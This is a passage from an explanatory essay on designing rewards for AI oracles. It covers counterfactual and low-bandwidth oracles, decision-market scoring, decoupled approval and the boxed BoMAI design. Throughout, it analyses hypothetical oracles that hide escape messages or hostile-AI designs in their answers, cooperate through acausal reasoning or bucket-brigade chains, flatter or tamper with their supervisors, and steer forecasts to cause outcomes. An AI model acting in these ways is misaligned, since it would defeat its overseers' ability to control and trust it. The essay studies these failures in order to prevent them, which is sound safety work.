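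People also can't review every possible outcome of a long series. They can check the 20 options for one choice, but a series of 20 such choices has about 10²⁶ possible outcomes. The only remaining protection against a dangerous combination is that the oracles have no incentive to look for one.

That incentive could fail if the oracles cooperate. In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong describes how many low-bandwidth oracles could each contribute a piece of a hostile AI, which would take over and give them all the maximum reward. Two counterfactual oracles would be enough if they write long answers. Each could use the least significant part of its answer to hide a design for an AI that rewards the other. A series of 20 short answers leaves much less room. Its 86 bits can't describe such an AI, though they could point to a design that already exists.

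Whether oracles would cooperate like this depends on their goals and how they reason, but the hybrid reduces the reward they lose by doing so. Suppose an oracle names a team worth 0.60 instead of one worth 0.70 to pass on part of a message. It loses 0.10 if people score every answer, but only 0.10/2,000 on average in the hybrid with 20 options, one random trial per erasure and an ε of 0.01.

The rule about stopping after an erasure also matters for oracles that write long messages. In another entry in *Contest*, cousin_it proposes asking an oracle to predict the message people would want to send back to themselves after a week. If people who don't see the prediction consult a second oracle that looks further ahead, their message can include that oracle's answer. A chain of such oracles could carry a message from a hostile AI decades in the future back to the present. Armstrong awarded cousin_it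 $150 for finding this flaw. The remedy worked out in the discussion under the entry is to stop using oracles for N days whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead has an erasure. "Erasure insurance" would compensate clients who have to wait.

The pauses can be long. Suppose people ask one question a week, ε is 0.01, and each erasure stops the questions for a year. An erasure occurs after about 100 questions on average, so the oracles are out of use about a third of the time. With an ε of 0.001, that share falls to about 5 per cent, but the oracles receive a tenth as many scores.

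A simpler suggestion in the contest was to ask several questions together and reward only the answers that people could later evaluate. An oracle could often guess which questions those are, and it would have no reason to answer the others well. It could not guess the result of a random draw made after it has answered.

### Why the list has to be short

Maria Shakhova entered a similar scheme for questions whose answer is an n-bit text that people can recognise as correct. In an erasure, they generate a random n-bit text and check whether it answers the question. The oracle earns 1 if the text is correct and matches the one it named, and 0 otherwise. The scheme avoids the flaw in sandfort's recipe because the oracle is not penalised for a mismatch.

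Shakhova assumes that some texts would persuade their readers to release the oracle, which would then receive the maximum reward whatever it had named. Let p be the probability that the randomly generated text is one of these. In an erasure, the correct answer has an expected reward of

2⁻ⁿ + p,

and any other answer has an expected reward of p. Naming a text that would free the oracle earns no more than naming gibberish, because it doesn't make people any more likely to generate that text. The correct answer is therefore best.

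It is best by only a tiny margin, though. For an answer of 20 bits, the extra reward is about one in a million. For 100 bits it is less than one in 10³⁰, and any other source of reward could easily outweigh it. In practice, a learning system would never see a match. A short list avoids this problem because its match probability of 1/m is large enough to matter. Wei Dai's entry about finding software bugs has four million possible answers, which is already too many for the method. With one random trial per erasure and an ε of 0.05, the experts would search the oracle's chosen location in only one episode in 80 million.

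Shakhova also pointed out that some wrong texts might convince the people checking them without persuading anyone to release the oracle. Suppose the real answer is hard to follow and people accept it 95 per cent of the time, but they accept a well-written wrong answer 99 per cent of the time. The oracle then picks the wrong one. Random scoring doesn't prevent this, though it does protect against a text that would free the oracle.

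People can avoid the long odds if they can say afterwards what answer they would have wanted. In one entry in *Contest*, the oracle chooses when to send an alert during a research programme, to warn people that continuing would produce useless or dangerous results. In an erasure, no alert arrives, and at the end of the programme people enter the time at which they wish they had received one. The oracle's penalty is the square of the difference between that time and the time it chose. People don't learn that an erasure has occurred until the programme ends, so they behave the same way up to the moment of the alert whether or not there is an erasure.

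The entry includes an infinite penalty for sending the wrong message, which does no harm here because only one message is possible. The squared error is more of a problem. If people are equally likely to wish the alert had come in month 2 or month 10, the oracle does best by sending it in month 6, which is either four months too late or four months too early.

Counterfactual oracles can also write the list that a low-bandwidth oracle chooses from. In an entry about international agreements, three counterfactual oracles each draft a treaty, for instance to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and a low-bandwidth oracle picks the draft most likely to achieve its goal. The entrant proposed rewarding the counterfactual oracle that wrote the winning draft, but this would reward it for a text that people had read and approved, giving it an incentive to write whatever would persuade them. Erasures are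 meant to remove that incentive.

### Is the hybrid any safer?

The entry concedes that the hybrid is "not any safer". A footnote explains that a counterfactual oracle's answer tends to be more self-fulfilling when the oracle is less certain. Even if nobody reads the answer, it is likely to score well if people come to believe the same thing for other reasons. For example, an oracle asked when a weak bank will fail might name a date that is already rumoured, since a rumour can cause a run. In a later correction, sandfort limited the claim to cases where the oracle's uncertainty is mainly about things its answer would affect, and where self-fulfilling answers score better than any alternative.

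In the grant example, this problem would arise only if the panel thought the AI had picked a team that in fact won by lot. Suppose again that team A deserves 0.70 and team C deserves 0.50, and that the panel adds 0.30b to C's score, where b is the probability it assigns to the AI having picked C. C then scores higher than A only if b is more than two thirds. A panel that knows C won by lot has no reason to add anything. But a panel that isn't told how the foundation chose C may reason that 95 per cent of funded teams are the AI's picks, and so give C 0.785. The foundation therefore has to tell the panel when a team has won by lot.

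With this precaution, the hybrid is safer than an ordinary low-bandwidth oracle in one important respect, because it shares the counterfactual oracle's protection against self-fulfilling answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that a counterfactual oracle lacks the ability to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) also finds that the incentive for self-fulfilling answers disappears, using a diagram that shows the actual world beside one in which nobody reads the answer.

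For the regulator's question about the bank, the hybrid removes the oracle's reason to answer "no" in order to cause a run, as long as the regulator only compares the answers with what happens. If the regulator instead picked one of the two answers at random during an erasure and published it, a published "no" would start the run and score 0.995, so the oracle would answer "no" again.

That danger exists for any option people have to carry out. In an erasure, the hybrid stops the oracle's answer from affecting the world, but the randomly drawn option still affects it, including the people who score that option. In the earlier example, funding ten small groups would score 0.80, while the large institute would score 0.95 because its staff would take over the panel. They would also do this if the institute were drawn at random, so the oracle still names it, and people follow that advice in 95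 per cent of episodes. The oracle would likewise name a team whose ordinary work impresses the panel more than a rival's better but more technical work.

A hostile AI that would reward the oracle is a less clear case. Suppose that it wins with probability pₒ if people carry out option o, and that the judges would otherwise give that option a score of Jₒ. If the hostile AI gives every oracle the maximum reward whatever it named, an option can't gain from this, because the lottery and not the oracle's answer decides which option people try. With x = 0, the oracle names the option with the highest value of

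(1 − pₒ) · Jₒ,

so it favours options that stop the hostile AI. But if the hostile AI pays only when the oracle named the option that people tried, the expected score of that option is pₒ + (1 − pₒ) · Jₒ, as it was for the ordinary low-bandwidth oracle. The oracle may then recommend letting the hostile AI win.

The hybrid's list also gives it advantages over a counterfactual oracle that writes freely. In *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, Michaël Trazzi worried that an untrained system might produce an escape message by chance. An untrained hybrid can only name an option that people have already reviewed. The scoring program only compares two numbers between 1 and 20, so the oracle has very little opportunity to attack it.

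Wei Dai raised the danger in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that a hostile party might seize the scoring system. Such a party also has less influence over an oracle that chooses from a short list than over one that writes long texts. Suppose it would give team C the full score of 1 and team A nothing. If the honest scores are 0.50 for C and 0.70 for A, the oracle would name C only if the chance of a takeover exceeded one sixth.

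The hybrid does not account for the useful effects of announcing a choice. The objection to counterfactual answers in Heitzig's *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* also applies to r(o), because r(o) measures how a team does after winning a lottery. If the AI's endorsement would raise the quality of team C's work from 0.50 to 0.80, the foundation would do better to choose C. The hybrid still names A, because a team that wins by lottery gets no endorsement, so r(o) leaves out that improvement.

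Scoring only a few cases lets people judge each one more carefully. If the foundation scores one grant in 20, it can spend 20 times as much on each assessment for the same total cost. It could hire outside specialists and give them months to study technical work that an ordinary panel would undervalue. This would help team 7, whose research is good but hard to follow. It would help with the institute only if the foundation appointed the outside judges before the draw and the institute could not replace them.

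## What does the theory of paying advisers say about these rewards?

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same difficulty with human advisers. A company must choose one of several investments, and an adviser forecasts how each would turn out. The company makes the investment with the best forecast and never learns how the others would have done, so it can check only one forecast. The adviser knows this and can influence which forecast gets checked. The grant has the same structure if the oracle forecasts every team's score and the foundation funds the team with the highest forecast.

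The research began with decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In an ordinary prediction market, traders bet on an event, and the price shows how likely they collectively think it is. A decision market consists of one such market for each option. The decision maker takes the option whose market looks best, pays out the bets in that market and cancels the bets in the others.

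### An adviser who hides the better option

Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.8 and option B with probability 0.1. People try the option with the higher forecast, and the adviser pays the squared error of that forecast, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. If the adviser is honest, people try A, and the average cost is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

If the adviser claims that A has only a 5 per cent chance, people try B. The forecast for B is honest, and it costs

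0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

The adviser therefore prefers the option that nearly always fails, because its result is easier to predict. The adviser loses no reward by lying about A, since nobody tries A.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this is a general problem. They assumed a single adviser, outcomes that are either good or bad, and a decision maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), their theorem shows that no symmetric scoring rule can then ensure that the decision maker chooses the best option and receives an accurate forecast for it. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, as squared error does. Under such a rule, an adviser expects the same reward for accurately forecasting an option with a 10 per cent chance of success as for one with a 90 per cent chance, and a larger reward than for one with an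 80 per cent chance.

Traders in a decision market face the same temptation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40 per cent chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third. Correcting only the solar forecast would make the company choose wind, and the trader would earn nothing because they hadn't improved the wind forecast. So the trader corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind is hopeless. The company then invests in solar, and the trader earns a reward for improving the solar forecast.

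### Trying every option with some probability

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to choose at random, with every option having some chance, and to divide the adviser's score by the probability of the option that people tried. If φ(a) is the probability of trying option a and S(a) the expected score for its forecast, the adviser expects

Σ φ(a) · S(a)/φ(a) = Σ S(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser's average pay is the same as if people had tried every option. Suppose people try the favourite with probability 0.9 and the other option with probability 0.1. Honest forecasts for A and B now have an average penalty of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Claiming 5 per cent for A raises A's part of the penalty to 0.16 + 0.75² = 0.72, and getting B tried more often no longer reduces the total.

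The theorem is that payments can make honesty about every option the adviser's only best policy, whatever the final decision is, if and only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen. It assumes that advisers maximise their expected payment, don't care which option people choose, and know that every option has a chance. Every option needs a chance because two advisers who disagree only about an option that people never try would earn the most from the same forecast, which can't match what both believe. There are technical exceptions with a single adviser, but Chen and colleagues doubt that these have any practical use.

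The hybrid applies this remedy with a random draw whose outcomes are equally likely, so the weights are equal and can be left out.

The first drawback, as with the hybrid, is that people sometimes carry out a bad option on purpose. In the example, this lowers the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.73. If people carry out B with a probability of only 0.001, the chance of success is 0.799, but the adviser's squared error on B is multiplied by 1,000. An honest adviser would then receive a penalty of 810 if B were carried out and succeeded. The average penalty for the forecast for B is still 0.09, but the penalty's standard deviation is about 8. Such noise is a problem for advisers who avoid risk and, as in the random comparison, for any system that has to learn from its scores.

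It also conflicts with capping the reward, which made the oracle less open to offers from a hostile AI. With 20 teams and an ε of 5 per cent, each team other than the leader again has a probability of 1/400. To keep the largest penalty at 1, the foundation must divide all the penalties by 400. In an ordinary episode, the oracle then risks a penalty of less than 0.003.

Chen and colleagues also worry that the threat may not be credible. Someone who has just learned that an option is terrible may refuse to carry it out if the draw selects it. An adviser who expects this refusal is back in the original situation.

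Later researchers have adopted the weighting anyway. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) uses it for choosing between public projects because plain decision markets are open to manipulation. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated learning agents that receive scores weighted this way. But *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using markets for real decisions as a hard problem in general.

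### Giving the adviser a share of the result

If people only need to know which option is best, they don't have to try bad ones. A company can offer its adviser a percentage of the profit and follow the recommendation every time. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable payment exists for anyone who wants the highest expected value, and for people with some other kinds of preference.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer model an adviser who recommends an option and forecasts its outcome to a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. The adviser cares only about the payment, which can depend on what happened but not on what would have happened under another option. They prove that a payment that doesn't distort the recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended option's expected value to the decision maker, and not about anything else in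 the forecast.

Suppose the best option has four equally likely outcomes and another option is certain to turn out badly. A standard accuracy score gives an honest forecast 0.25 on average for the best option and 1 for the bad one, so an adviser rewarded by this score recommends the bad option. Any bonus for getting the details right encourages advisers to recommend options whose details are easy to predict.

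The payments that do work amount to selling the adviser shares in the project at rising prices. Each share pays the value y that the project achieves, and in the simplest version the price of the next share equals the number already bought. An adviser who expects a value of μ buys shares until the price reaches μ. Buying v shares, which amounts to reporting v, earns

v · y − v²/2.

With v = μ, the adviser's expected profit is μ²/2. Option A is worth 0.32 to the adviser and option B 0.005, so the adviser recommends A and reports 0.8. The adviser's profit is half the reward that Armstrong and O'Rourke's recipe gives with g(o) = o². That reward is y² minus the squared error, and the y² term makes a success worth more than a failure.

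Rewarding an ordinary low-bandwidth oracle with the panel's score is like giving it one free share, so its reward was already sound in that respect. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that the reward must be a linear function of the value achieved. Rewarding the oracle for its margin over a random rival satisfies this rule, but rewarding it for winning doesn't, which is why the reward for winning favoured a safe criticism of a plan over one that might expose a fatal flaw.

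With several advisers, none can be allowed to profit when the project fails, so the market can't accept bets against it. The decision maker also can't generally pay advisers according to how much they changed its mind. An adviser whose information turns out to be useless may still earn a good return on the shares.

### Asking about an action that nobody took

Both remedies require waiting for a result. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes having a supervisor rate actions directly. To deal with the possibility that the system's actions influence the rating, the system draws two actions independently from the same probabilities at each step. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

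Suppose an assistant can either answer a question or flatter its supervisor. An unflattered supervisor would rate answering at 0.7 and flattering at 0.2, but flattery adds 0.8 to the supervisor's next rating. If the supervisor rates what the assistant just did, flattering gets 1.0 and answering gets 0.7, so the assistant learns to flatter. If the supervisor instead rates a separately drawn action, and the assistant flatters half the time, both ratings rise by 0.4 on average. Answering then gets 1.1 and flattering gets 0.6, so the assistant learns to answer.

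The proof requires that tampering add the same amount to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues admit that this is often false. They call an action self-aggrandizing if it improves only its own ratings. If flattery made the supervisor add 0.8 only when rating flattery, flattery's average rating would be 0.2 + 0.8f, where f is how often the assistant flatters. This exceeds 0.7 once f is above 62.5 per cent. An assistant that flatters less often than that would still learn to stop, but one that flatters more often would learn to do it always. Uesato and colleagues likewise suspect that the method still works if such actions are rare enough during training.

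The experiments used agents that collected apples in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each rating was stored in that world as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. A neural network trained on the true rewards served as the supervisor, and it did not penalize tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, rewarded over the whole episode | 78% | 1.0 |
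| Q-learning, rated on the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, rated on a separate action | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, rated on the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, rated on a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent couldn't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from rating each action by itself, which removed the reason to set up later tampering. The separate draw removed much of the remaining tampering. Penalising the agent whenever a detector noticed tampering failed badly. That agent tampered in 84 per cent of episodes because it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed. The figures are averages of only two training runs, and no person rated anything.

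The method appeals to the foundation because it can get a rating for a team without funding it. But the panel would rate a proposal instead of a year's work, so it would have to predict what the oracle was supposed to help it find out. The method might also help with the policy of giving all the money to one institute, which is a self-aggrandizing action in Uesato and colleagues' terms. If the foundation had already adopted that policy, the institute's staff would be on the panel and would rate it highly. Under this method, the present panel would rate the policy while the foundation was carrying out another.

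### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Dividing by the probability cancels the adviser's influence on which option people try, but not the forecast's effect on how that option turns out. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study an adviser whose announcement p changes the true probability to f(p). They count a forecast as honest if it is still accurate after people hear it, so that f(p) = p.

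Suppose a fundraising campaign's chance of reaching its target is 20 per cent plus half of whatever chance the adviser announces. The only honest forecast is 40 per cent, and its expected squared error is 0.24. If the adviser announces zero, the chance falls to 20 per cent and the expected squared error falls to 0.20. The adviser does better with a forecast it knows is wrong, because that forecast makes the outcome more predictable.

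Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, where only the true belief normally earns the most, can reward a dishonest forecast most when the forecast influences the outcome. This can happen even if the influence is weak enough to leave just one honest forecast. If people's reactions vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of exactly zero or one. In the researchers' simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

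They also give a limit on the error,

|p − f(p)| ≤ L_f · L_G / γ.

Here L_f measures how strongly forecasts move the outcome, L_G how much the adviser gains by changing what there is to forecast, and γ how sharply the rule penalises small errors. For questions with two outcomes, a suitable rule can make the right side arbitrarily small. For example, using g(o) = e^(Ko) in Armstrong and O'Rourke's recipe makes the error in the fundraising case exactly 0.5/K. With K = 10, the adviser announces 50 per cent when the true chance is 45 per cent, and with K = 50, it announces 42 per cent when the true chance is 41 per cent.

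But the stakes become absurdly uneven. With K = 50, a small error in a forecast near 90 per cent lowers the reward by about 72 billion times as much as the same error near 40 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no rule can make the limit arbitrarily small for questions with three or more outcomes, such as when an oracle forecasts which of 20 things will happen.

In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank run, announcing a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a run makes that the true chance. The forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank. The exponential rule gives a larger reward for higher honest forecasts, so people who use it should ask for the chance that the bank survives.

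Oesterheld and colleagues found that training can also lead to honest forecasts if the forecaster corrects its errors without accounting for its own influence. The company forecast that settled at 10.5 is an example.

### Making two forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* removes the reward for steering by paying each of two forecasters its own accuracy score minus the other's, so the payments add up to zero. Making the outcome easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it. People choose the option that has the most favourable forecast from either forecaster.

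In the earlier example with options A and B, suppose both forecasters know the true chances. If both are honest, people try A and each forecaster earns zero. If one claims that A has a 5 per cent chance, people still see the other's forecast of 80 per cent and try A. The liar's expected error is 0.75² larger than the other's, so it loses 0.56. If one tries to get B chosen by giving it 90 per cent, people try B and the liar loses 0.64. If both understate A, either can gain by telling the truth. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that in every equilibrium people take the option that is best according to either forecaster's beliefs, and the forecast for that option is accurate. No one has to try a bad option, but the forecasts for untried options may still be wrong.

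The same payment corrects the fundraising forecast. Suppose backers respond to the average of two forecasts. If both forecasts are zero, the true chance is 20 per cent, and either forecaster can gain by moving closer to it. Once both forecast 40 per cent, neither can gain by changing its forecast. In the bank example, however, two rivals could settle on the forecast that causes the run, since neither is paid to prefer the forecast that avoids it.

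This protection depends on the forecasters having the same information. Suppose A has an 80 per cent chance and B has a 70 per cent chance, but the second forecaster believes B has only 10. The first can get B tried by announcing 81 per cent for it. Its own forecast is then wrong by 11 points and its rival's by 60, so it gains about 0.35 by steering people to the worse option. Two copies of one model would usually have the same information, but copies would probably also find it easiest to cooperate if they have any goal beyond these payments.

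### When the outcome is a panel's opinion

Chen and colleagues assume that the chance of each outcome is fixed once people have chosen an option. Rainfall at a weather station meets this assumption, but a panel's score meets it only if the panel sees neither the forecasts nor the oracle's favourite. If the panel repeats whatever forecast it sees, every forecast gets a perfect score and the payment doesn't reward accuracy. Competition between forecasters doesn't fix this, because if two of them agree on a wrong figure, the panel repeats it and both are scored as right.

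The theorems about shares carry over more easily, because they apply to any number that people want to be high. But if that number is the panel's score, they guarantee only that the oracle recommends the option with the highest score. If the institute's staff would take over the panel and award 0.95, recommending the institute is consistent with the theorems, and an oracle that owns a share of the score has an incentive for the takeover to happen.

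Under the weighted scheme, the oracle has no incentive to favor any policy, because its expected payment is the same whichever one the foundation chooses. It will still forecast 0.95 for the institute, and a foundation that automatically takes the highest forecast will still choose the institute.

This indifference would disappear if the oracle had its own reasons to prefer a policy. Craig Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), designed payments that compensate an adviser when an honest forecast leads to a decision it dislikes. His model assumes that the decision doesn't affect the quantity being forecast, but grants do affect it. The foundation would also need some idea of what the oracle wanted and how strongly it wanted it.

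An indifferent oracle can safely answer more questions. The foundation could ask it to forecast, for each policy, both the panel's rating and the number of panel seats that any one institute will hold in a year. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem rules out rewarding the second forecast when the foundation always follows a recommendation, because the oracle would favour policies that make the seats easy to predict. With weighted random trials, the foundation can reward both forecasts and foresee the takeover, but it must accept a small chance of having to hand the programme to the institute.

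## What if the AI cares about more than the current question?

An adviser that doesn't care which option people choose this year may still care how the choice affects next year's payments. Every reward scheme for oracles rules this out by assuming an episodic reward, meaning the oracle gives no weight to anything after the current episode. In *Contest*, Armstrong also requires each oracle to run for one episode, get its reward before the episode ends and answer no other questions in the meantime.

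Suppose the foundation asks the same oracle to name a team every year. The best team would score 0.70 each time. Another team would score 0.40, but its leader would then join the panel and score every later choice 0.95. An episodic oracle names the best team. An oracle that adds up its rewards over the years loses 0.30 in the first year and gains 0.25 in each later year by naming the other team, so it does so if it expects to answer for at least three years. If it expects to continue indefinitely but discounts later rewards, it names the other team when it values each year's reward at more than about 55 per cent of the previous year's. Limiting the oracle to a short list doesn't prevent this, because both teams are on the list.

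Random scoring makes it even more important that the AI cares only about the current question. A reader of *Oracle paper* asked what would stop a counterfactual oracle from answering every question with a message that persuades people to release it. Somebody would eventually read the message, and the oracle would collect the maximum reward. An oracle that looked beyond its episode would give up little by trying this, because honest answers earn so little. With an ε of 1 per cent, a perfect answer worth 1 has an expected reward of 0.01. If a released oracle collects 100, as in the escape model, the message has the higher expected reward once it persuades more than about one reader in 10,000. In that model, where people reward the oracle for every answer, the threshold is about one reader in a hundred.

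Armstrong replied that an oracle with an episodic reward has no interest in the long term, and that its episode ends before anyone reads the message.

### Two safe halves of a dangerous answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that one oracle rewarded across several questions is much like several oracles with one question each. Either can build something dangerous out of answers that are safe alone.

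In the earlier example, two oracles each supply half of a ten-bit answer. Reviewers can check the 32 halves available to each oracle, but those halves combine into 1,024 possible messages.

Suppose people can score only the complete answer. Both oracles earn 0.99 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. One of the 1,024 messages leads to their release with probability q, and its first half differs from that of the correct answer. If the first oracle supplies that half, the second can no longer complete a correct answer. The second oracle then earns nothing for an honest half and expects 100q for finishing the message, so it does. The first oracle can foresee this, so it starts the message whenever 100q exceeds 0.99. The oracles don't have to communicate or agree on anything beforehand.

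Rewarding the first oracle before starting the second removes the first oracle's reason to begin the message. The second oracle could still complete a dangerous message if the correct first half happened to begin one. But only 32 complete messages are possible by then, and people can review them all before asking the second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that break into small parts, so that people can verify each part before going on to the next. The series of questions under random scoring instead avoids the problem by stopping at the first erasure.

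Another comment under *Oracle paper* describes how oracles could help free one another even if each one cares only about its own episode. An oracle may expect earlier oracles to have reasoned as it does. If it gives a message that helps to free oracles, that is evidence that they did too, and that one of them may already be free and about to release the others. The oracle's answer doesn't cause any of this, so the argument might sway an oracle that treats its choice as evidence about the choices of others, but it would not sway one that counts only the effects of its answer.

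### The bucket chain

A chain of counterfactual oracles could carry a hostile AI's message back to the present, but only if the oracles' prediction periods overlap. In *Contest*, cousin_it called such a chain a "bucket brigade."

Suppose each oracle predicts the message that people a week later will want to send back. People ask oracle A on day 0 and oracle B on day 5, and a hostile AI would take over on day 10. If an erasure hides B's answer, the scoring program compares that answer with the message that exists on day 12, when the hostile AI controls it. B therefore predicts whatever the hostile AI would write, such as instructions for building that AI immediately.

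If there is no erasure, people read B's answer on day 5, and the hostile AI may be running by day 6, early enough to control the day 7 message that the program uses to score A. So A predicts the instructions too, and people read them on day 0. The two oracles have brought the takeover forward from day 10 to about day 1, although each only made an accurate prediction. This still requires the hostile AI to be willing to act for the sake of a world that, from its point of view, didn't happen.

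The chain works because people still consult B in the world that A predicts. If they pause all oracles for seven days after A's answer is erased, B never runs in that world, and the hostile AI arrives on day 10, too late to affect A's score.

A pause doesn't help if the hostile AI arises within those seven days without any oracle's help. Shorter prediction periods make this less likely. Before the discussion turned to the pause, cousin_it had suggested using only short-range oracles and never starting one during another's prediction period. He noted that this would need worldwide coordination and would protect only the past. The safety of today's answer depends on people keeping to the rule next week, when they will be tempted to break it to get more out of their oracles. The pause has the same weakness, since a competitor can run an oracle during it.

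He concluded at the time that people shouldn't use oracles with long answers at all. Wei Dai thought this was too absolute, because using them might still be the best option.

### The reward people specify and the goal a model acquires

A pause and a strict order of questions help only if the oracle cares just about its own episode. When a commenter on *Oracle paper* asked whether this simply assumed that the AI would "play nice", Armstrong answered that people give the oracle its goal, so they can make the goal episodic and train the oracle accordingly.

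With current methods, people choose a reward or a measure of error, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until it performs well. They don't write a goal into the model directly. A model that pursues the current episode's reward will perform well, but so may a model with a different goal that leads to the same behaviour during training. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model that pursues the objective people trained it on. Wei Dai listed it in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* among the problems that erasure doesn't solve. The discussion under his post covered whether training itself favours models that act for later episodes, and whether a model might care about later episodes even if training doesn't favour doing so.

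A commenter called Ofer answered the first question with an extreme training algorithm. At the end of each episode, the algorithm keeps the model unchanged if it achieved its goal and randomizes all its parameters if it failed. Each update depends only on the current episode, but after a long time the algorithm will probably have settled on a model that keeps succeeding, perhaps because that model's actions make later episodes easier.

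Suppose a model that ignores the future succeeds in 90 per cent of episodes, so it lasts ten episodes on average before failing. A model that makes later episodes easier succeeds in 99.9 per cent and lasts a thousand on average. Even if only one in 50 randomly chosen models is of the second type, such models will be in use about two thirds of the time.

Wei Dai replied that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, should behave differently. After each episode, it changes the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error in that episode. This discourages accepting a larger error now for a smaller one later. Ofer came to agree, but thought his own argument still applied to evolutionary algorithms, which keep successful models and discard the rest.

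Christiano didn't consider Ofer's algorithm episodic, because it effectively optimises total performance and ignores the boundaries between episodes. When Wei Dai asked how anyone could tell without running the algorithm, Christiano suggested asking whether having a given property makes a model more likely to be produced by the algorithm. In Ofer's case, taking actions that lead to high rewards in future episodes clearly does, since any model that survives for long must take such actions. Christiano saw no obvious mechanism that would have this effect in ordinary algorithms. He added that most of them are known to converge, at least roughly, on maximising each episode's reward, but that no mechanical test can establish this for a new algorithm.

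This distinction mostly fits the two-option experiments by Krueger and colleagues, although plain Q-learning sometimes failed there without any selection among learners.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, was more worried about the second question. He used the term "non-myopia" for caring about later episodes and thought it could arise even if training didn't select for it. Models that care about the future might be easier for training to find. In reinforcement learning, for example, an agent may learn to value rewards several steps ahead within an episode. If its actions in one episode can affect the next, as they can in the real world, the natural generalisation is to value rewards in later episodes too, since the boundary between episodes exists only in the training process.

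Wei Dai doubted that this would happen to a counterfactual oracle trained by gradient descent. Such an oracle gives one answer per episode, so it need not learn to value later steps. If some of its parameters controlled how far ahead it looked, training would keep adjusting them until it looked no further than the current answer. The argument is plausible when looking ahead makes the oracle less accurate. But an oracle that cares about later episodes and can't yet influence them gives the same answers as one that doesn't care about them, so training has no error to correct.

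Hubinger gave a precise example of what training can't distinguish. In *Contest* he had proposed a counterfactual oracle that helps people answer a question by answering smaller questions for them. He worried that its separate answers might combine to make people easier to predict. To prevent this, he considered taking the error on each question and subtracting the average error on the others. If making people more predictable reduced all the errors equally, it would not help an oracle whose goal was to minimise the difference.

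But the subtracted term doesn't depend on the answer the algorithm is currently correcting. If the error is L and the term is c, a small change to the answer changes L − c by as much as it changes L. Gradient descent therefore makes the same corrections with or without the term. Training on two objectives can produce the same model even if they would give an oracle different incentives.

In the same discussion, Christiano concluded more generally that people should reason from what training selects, not from incentives. Someone reasoning from incentives would say that the oracle won't manipulate anyone because manipulation doesn't increase the episodic reward, but this assumes the oracle is trying to maximise that reward. He wanted arguments that some possible model has the desired property and that training will find a model with that property. Wei Dai observed that this was an objection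 to the contest itself, which asked entrants to reason from the oracle's motives.

The objection applies equally to the calculations in favour of each reward scheme. They show which answer an oracle would choose if it maximised the reward, but not that training would produce such an oracle. They are still useful for ruling schemes out, because if the reward favours a bad answer, better training makes the problem worse. In the regulator example, the reward for a correct forecast favoured publishing "no", which caused a bank run.

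### Shutting the scorer in with the AI

People can try to ensure that nothing the AI causes in the outside world can affect its score before the score is given, instead of relying on the AI's lack of interest in the future. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose locking the scorer in a room with the AI to do this.

The design is called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. The AI prints text on a screen, and a human operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is shut. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and the AI gets a reward of zero for every remaining step. If the AI persuaded the operator to leave after step 40 of a 100-step episode, it could lose up to 60 points. Nothing the operator does outside can change the rewards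 of that episode, because it has already ended.

If BoMAI understands this, it has no use for power over the outside world, even if it sees how to get it. But it has to learn where its rewards come from, and its experience fits more than one explanation. The reward might be the number the operator types or the number the computer stores, which are the same as long as nobody has tampered with the computer's memory. If BoMAI believed its reward was the stored number, it might trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that would later change that number to the maximum. The counterfactual oracle's training leaves a similar ambiguity between its real error and the recorded one.

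Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour explanations that need little memory to predict the events of an episode. An explanation that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, needing 20 extra cells divides the starting weight by about a million. Predicting the room alone should take less memory than predicting both the room and the outside world, so BoMAI should come to treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless explanations approaches one.

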